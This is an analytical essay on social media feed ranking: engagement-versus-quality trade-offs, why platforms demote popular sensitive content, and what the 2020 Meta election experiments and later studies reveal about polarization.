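In Cunningham's model, being more selective increases the benefit or harm implied by a platform's correlation, but never turns one into the other. If the measure's errors have heavy tails, however, a measure that works well for mild selection can fail among the highest-scoring posts. It isn't clear which case fits a real feed. A predicted chance of a click can't exceed 1, so its errors can't follow a power law, but the number of times people will reshare a post has no such limit. Facebook found that users were especially critical of posts in the top 1 or 2% by reach, which is consistent with this kind of failure.

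A single correlation can also hide differences between topics, each of which has its own ellipse in the model. Engagement may be a better guide to quality for recipes than for political news. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook acted on such a difference in 2021 by removing the weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Two other platforms at their workshop also ranked political and health content differently from other content.

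Another assumption is that predictions are calibrated, meaning that of the posts with a predicted 10% chance of a like, 10% get one. Without calibration, the ellipse describes what the company expects rather than what happens. Calibrated predictions can still be weak. If predicted survey answers have a correlation of 0.2 with real ones, as one platform reported, the calibrated predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers. The maximum gain, γσ₂, is then a fifth of what perfect predictions would allow.

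Prediction error also changes the best weights. In the model of Milli and colleagues, the ideal weight on a behavior is proportional to how well the behavior separates good items from bad ones, divided by the variance of the prediction error. If comments are twice as informative as likes but their predictions have four times the error variance, comments should get half the weight of likes.

The ellipse also treats items as independent, so the tenth cat video is worth as much as the first and no post affects the reach of another. In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024) modeled a network in which posts spread through retweets, and asked how much engagement a platform would lose by guaranteeing every user some posts of every type. Their formula puts the loss at no more than 20% when there are four types, each user must see at least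 0.1 posts of each type per round, and the average chance of a retweet is at least half the maximum. With real Twitter data, the loss was far below the worst case. Their frontier need not be an ellipse, but a company could use it to see how tight the trade-off is.

The weakest assumption is that creators keep making the same things. A publisher who learns that angry reactions count five times as much as likes has a reason to make people angry. According to leaked Facebook documents quoted by Milli and colleagues, European political parties felt the 2018 change had forced them to "skew negative". If creators respond like this, the distribution of posts changes, and the ellipse the company measured no longer applies.

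Milli and colleagues give a case in which users are unaffected. Two creators with identical costs compete for first place and put the same effort into gaming the score, so the ranking doesn't change and only the creators are worse off. But the model assumes that the true value of each item is fixed. The parties complained that they had changed what they were saying, which a user would notice.

### Why good weights are hard to find

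Even if all the assumptions held, a company that wanted to maximize retention would need to know how each kind of engagement affects it. The company could run an experiment, the obvious way to find out, but the effects are tiny. Suppose half of all users open an app on a given day, and the company wants to detect a rise to 50.05%. By the usual rule of thumb, it would need one day's data from about 16 million people in each group. Twitter has published weights for ten behaviors, and testing three values of each would mean 59,049 combinations. Varying several weights at once reduces the number of groups, but the company then has to assume that the effects combine in a simple way.

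The search for the best weights also gets harder as a company gets closer to them, because retention changes little near its peak. In the invented example with three correlations, retention peaks at a quality weight of about 0.76, but any weight between 0.5 and 1 gets within 3% of the peak. A company that can't tell two sets of weights apart in a huge experiment therefore loses little retention by choosing the wrong one. It may still lose a lot of something else, such as quality, which nearly triples in the same example as the weight rises from 0.5 to 1.

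In ordinary usage data, the correlation between commenting and returning partly reflects differences between users. Comparing the same person on different days doesn't isolate the effect of commenting, because a free evening can lead to both more comments and more visits. A company that treated the correlation as causal would put too much weight on comments and show users too many arguments.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) partly avoid the wait for long-run results by combining several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one, much as a cancer trial might use tumor size to predict survival. For a feed, clicks, watch time and survey answers from the first two weeks could stand in for retention a year later. The method works only if the short-term outcomes capture every way a change to the feed affects the long-term outcome. An index built on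 watch time alone would have wrongly predicted the long-run effect of YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which lowered watch time at first.

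## Why do platforms demote popular content, and what harm can experiments detect?

Clickbait gradually drives users away, but Cunningham observes that sensitive content typically keeps them on the platform. A company that cared only about retention would therefore demote clickbait and leave sensitive content alone. Platforms limit sensitive content too, and he thinks they do so mainly because of pressure from people other than their users.

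The public evidence that sensitive content is engaging is fairly strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, which found that people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. But sharing doesn't show that people will return to the platform. The nearest thing to public evidence on retention is the browser-extension test that hid toxic posts, and it lasted only six weeks. Readers mostly have to rely on what Cunningham learned inside two companies for evidence of long-run effects.

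The workshop paper includes toxicity and nudity scores among quality scores, while Cunningham's own essay separates sensitive content from low-quality content. The workshop participants' general belief that many quality scores raise retention could therefore hold for clickbait scores but not for nudity scores.

### Why limit content that users like?

Cunningham's sixth observation is that platforms don't want sensitive content but don't want to be seen removing it. Controversial posts cause trouble with the media, advertisers, app stores, politicians, regulators, employees and investors, whether or not users enjoy them. An advertiser may leave if its ads appear beside racial slurs, and Apple or Google can drop an app from its store. The workshop paper gives a similar list of reasons for caring about quality, and adds "intrinsic ethical reasons", which Cunningham's summary of his essay leaves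 out.

A platform also gets into trouble when it judges what is offensive, especially in politics. If it demotes a post for being hateful, the person who wrote it can dispute the label, and a politician can take up the complaint. Cunningham says platforms therefore prefer to target sensitive content through properties that correlate with it, and to justify the result by citing retention or what users want.

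Facebook has used several measures that would suit this purpose, including how much traffic a website attracts by itself, how central it is in the network of links between sites, and how diverse the people who engage with it are. The company can calculate all of these without having anyone read an article. As in the trade-off model, penalizing one property also reduces others that tend to occur with it.

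An imperfect proxy causes platforms to demote the wrong posts. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and the proxy catches 60 of them along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The platform then demotes 150 posts, 60% of them harmless, and misses 40 hateful ones. People whose harmless posts are demoted can't easily object, because the stated reason for the demotion isn't the real one.

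In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg justified demotion by appealing to user preference. He wrote that people engage more with content as it gets close to the line of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." This seems to conflict with Cunningham's claim that companies were often disappointed by how positive users felt about sensitive material, though the two may be describing different questions or different kinds of post. Cunningham would also expect an executive to say what Zuckerberg said, but that doesn't make it false.

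### Choosing a question for its answer

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world". According to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the question was "meant to support demotion models" that would reduce unwanted negative experiences.

The workshop paper reports that several platforms had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers correlated with the platforms' existing quality or integrity scores. It notes that a company can experiment until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention."

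Suppose a company has a model that detects misinformation but doesn't want to defend using it. It asks random groups of users three questions about posts and correlates the answers with the model's misinformation scores. The correlation is −0.05 for "Do you like this post?", −0.15 for "Is it worth your time?", and −0.30 for "Is it good for the world?" (These numbers are also invented.) The company picks the last question, trains a model to predict the answers, and demotes posts with low predictions. It can then truthfully say that it demotes what users consider bad for the world, without mentioning that it tried two other questions or that users might have liked the same posts.

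Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the survey wording "good for the world" because it correlated with other measures of misinformation. The workshop paper cites Cunningham's own 2023 writing for this, so it doesn't independently confirm his account. The internal document is better evidence, but it establishes only the survey's purpose and doesn't show how many wordings the company rejected.

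A company that believes its misinformation scores are right might reasonably survey users to check whether they agree, and the workshop authors say such surveys can make demotion more legitimate. If the company chose its question in advance, agreement is evidence that users share its judgment. The evidence is much weaker if the company tried 20 questions and picked the one with the most agreement. The company could show which it did by publishing every wording it tested.

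Whatever the motive, the method can work. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, even though the survey question wasn't about whether a post is true. That reduction is useful, but most of the misinformation stayed in people's feeds.

### Does Meta's retreat in 2025 fit?

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, user-written corrections like those Twitter already had. The BayNet's *Meta Ends Fact-Checking Restrictions* reported that Meta would also reduce demotions of flagged posts. Zuckerberg said automated filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that for lesser ones the company would act only after someone reported a post. The filters would also "require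 much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

Meta said it made the change because it had been making too many mistakes. It said up to 20% of its removals in December 2024, when it was taking down millions of posts a day, might have been errors. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* accepts that Zuckerberg was frustrated with the error rates, but also attributes the change to fear of retribution from Donald Trump, who was about to take office.

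The political explanation fits Cunningham's account well. If Meta had been demoting this content because it drove users away, a change of president would have given it no reason to stop. Community Notes also fits, since it moves the judgment from the company to its users. Meta's openness fits less well. Cunningham describes companies that make changes quietly and talk about retention and user preference, whereas Zuckerberg announced these changes himself and talked about mistakes.

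In any case, this only weakly confirms Cunningham's account, which includes pressure in both directions and so could explain more moderation as easily as less. A sharper test would be whether Meta kept demoting clickbait and spam. On his account it should do so under any president, because those demotions benefit the company.

Better classifiers might reduce the errors. In a 2023 note, which he summarizes in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham argued that AI will favor defenders where human judgment is the ground truth and attackers where external reality is. Hate speech seems to fall in the first category and false news reports in the second. If he is right, platforms will get better at detecting the sensitive content they are reluctant to judge openly, while misinformation becomes harder to catch. Inaccurate detection would then be less of an excuse for leaving hateful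 posts up, but removing them would still be politically risky.

### What can a test on users detect?

If sensitive content keeps people coming back, and many of them like it, neither retention nor an item-level survey will reveal much of the harm it does. Companies have therefore also tried user-level surveys, such as Meta's TRIPS, which asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days.

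Broader outcomes are harder to change. The table combines results that Cunningham and colleagues collected with Cunningham's figure for the 2020 election experiments.

| Outcome | Change tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Views of misinformation | "Worth your time" predictions in political ranking, 15 days | Down 12% |
| Comparing oneself unfavorably with others | Hiding likes on Instagram | Down 2% |
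| Top rating for satisfaction | Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking, 2018 | Up 0.5% |
| General well-being | The same ranking, survey of 100,000 people with a six-month holdout | No difference found |
| Dislike of the other party | Three changes to Facebook's feed, 2020 | Under 0.03 standard deviations |

One platform at the workshop summarized the lesson as "a narrow scope works." A company can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but it will struggle to make teenagers happier in general.

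Averages can also hide concentrated harm. An average change of 1% might come from a 10% change for a tenth of users. Diet videos are harmless to most people but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. A test that finds no average effect on well-being could therefore miss serious damage to a small group. Some workshop participants frequently saw large differences between groups, while others thought they were rare.

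### The 2020 election experiments

The largest public tests of a feed's political effects took place around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess of Princeton and 16 other academics worked with researchers at Meta, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs. Meta didn't pay the academics. The team published four papers in July 2023, three of which reported experiments on users' feeds:

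- One group of users received a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking.
- Another group stopped seeing reshared posts.
- A third group saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, found that such sources supplied most of what Americans saw on Facebook, though political information and news made up only a small part of it.

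The researchers compared each group's attitudes with those of users whose feeds had not changed. They were mainly interested in affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters, rather than disagreement about policy. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, they had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce both the dislike and the disagreement.

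Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who wrote that the changes to the feed "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". Any improvement was too small to measure, and removing reshared posts made people less informed.

In his evaluation of the experiments, Cunningham objects to saying that a change had no effect, which is shorthand for saying that any effect was smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations. By comparison, affective polarization in the US has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. He complains that most discussion of the results was "distressingly non-quantitative", and that few people asked how large an effect the experiments should have found if social media were to blame.

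By the usual rule of thumb, detecting even an effect of 0.03 takes about 18,000 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. Researchers need fewer people if they know what each person thought beforehand.

### From a small effect to a large one

Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media on polarization is likely 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. He bases this rough estimate on differences in depth, breadth, duration, timing, category and population. The experiments reduced a person's exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%. They changed a user's feed but not the feeds of friends and family. They lasted a month and a half by his reckoning, while many people have used social media for more than a decade. They also took place after Facebook had already sharply reduced the partisan content in circulation.

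The multiplier depends heavily on how effects build up. Going from 15% to all political content would multiply the effect by about 7, and going from six weeks to ten years by another 80. If both applied in full, the total effect would be more than 500 times the measured one, and an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would become 16, which is absurd. Cunningham's figure of 10 or 20 therefore implies that most of the effect fades or levels off with time. That is plausible, but a six-week experiment can't measure how fast it happens.

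Cunningham concludes that the results are consistent with social media being "entirely responsible" for the growth of polarization. The figures in his summary do not support this as stated. An effect of 0.03 multiplied by 10 or 20 comes to 0.3 or 0.6, but explaining the full increase of 1.1 would take a multiplier of about 37.

Cunningham says polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. If it grew steadily, only about 0.55 of the 1.1 increase came afterwards. With a multiplier of 20, social media could have caused all of that later growth without exceeding the experiments' limit of 0.03. With a multiplier of 10, the same effect would have appeared in the experiments as 0.055, well above the limit. So either social media caused less than all of the later growth, or the multiplier is near the top of Cunningham's range or beyond it.

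Other critics think no multiplier can fix the design. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, by Iyer and a co-author, argues that the experiments do not test the most robust criticism of social media, which is that optimizing for engagement rewards people for producing divisive content. A politician who has learned to attack opponents because attacks spread will keep doing so when a few thousand voters get a chronological feed. Both those voters and the comparison group will see posts shaped by the same incentive.

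A chronological feed may also be a poor stand-in for a less polarizing one. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), an essay by a former colleague of Cunningham's, points out that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Turning off the ranking could therefore have removed some causes of hostility and added others. The essay also says Meta was wrong to claim that the research exonerated it, and cites a review by Cunningham and Dean Eckles for the point that the data are too noisy to detect small effects that might compound.

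### Why Cunningham still doubts that social media is the main cause

Cunningham argues that the experiments can't rule out social media as a cause of polarization, but he says other evidence suggests it probably isn't the largest one. Much of the growth in polarization since 2014 was among people without internet access. Partisan talk also spreads through cable television and talk radio, and other countries took up social media without a similar increase in polarization. His former colleague's essay lists Britain, Japan and Germany as places where affective polarization fell.

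In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro made a related comparison between American demographic groups and found what the title states. This counts against the view that the harm comes from looking at a feed. It counts less against Iyer's view, because people who never go online still hear politicians and journalists who do. Cunningham's own multiplier allows for effects on friends and family, so he can't treat people without internet access as an unaffected comparison group. The comparison between countries doesn't have this weakness, but it doesn't rule out that social media does more harm in a country with two hostile parties and partisan television.

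An experiment that removes Facebook entirely avoids the problem of small doses. In 2018 researchers had people deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the midterm elections, and reported that this made them less informed and, by some measures, less polarized. The former colleague's essay notes that their index of polarization included how much news people saw from their own side, which most political scientists would regard as a possible cause of polarization. Without that item the effect on the index was not statistically significant, and neither was the separate effect on affective polarization. This supports Cunningham's doubts, although four weeks is again a short time.

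### Later experiments

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which appeared in March 2026, reports another result from the 2020 project. The researchers removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election, studying 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on polarization or political knowledge. Most presidential ads were aimed at the party's own supporters, and the most common type was fundraising, so the ads probably had little opportunity to change people's minds.

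An experiment with a different design found a clear effect on how people feel about the other party. Researchers built a browser extension that reorders a person's feed as it loads, without the platform's help, and tested it on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others. Feelings toward the other party shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among people who saw fewer of these posts and colder among those who saw more.

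If people's ratings have a standard deviation of around 20 points, two points is about 0.1 standard deviations. That is more than three times the limit Cunningham gives for the 2020 experiments, even though the test was about a quarter as long. This is most likely because the extension targeted hostile posts directly, while the 2020 experiments changed the feed in ways that affected them only incidentally. The platforms and elections were also different.

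Cunningham's multiplier can't simply be applied to this result. Multiplying 0.1 by ten or twenty would give one or two standard deviations. One is about equal to the whole growth of the past 40 years, and two is nearly double it. The dose was much more concentrated than in 2020, so the result should be scaled up less, and some of the effect may disappear once the feed returns to normal. To measure how much disappears, researchers would need to run such an extension for months and question people again after switching it off.
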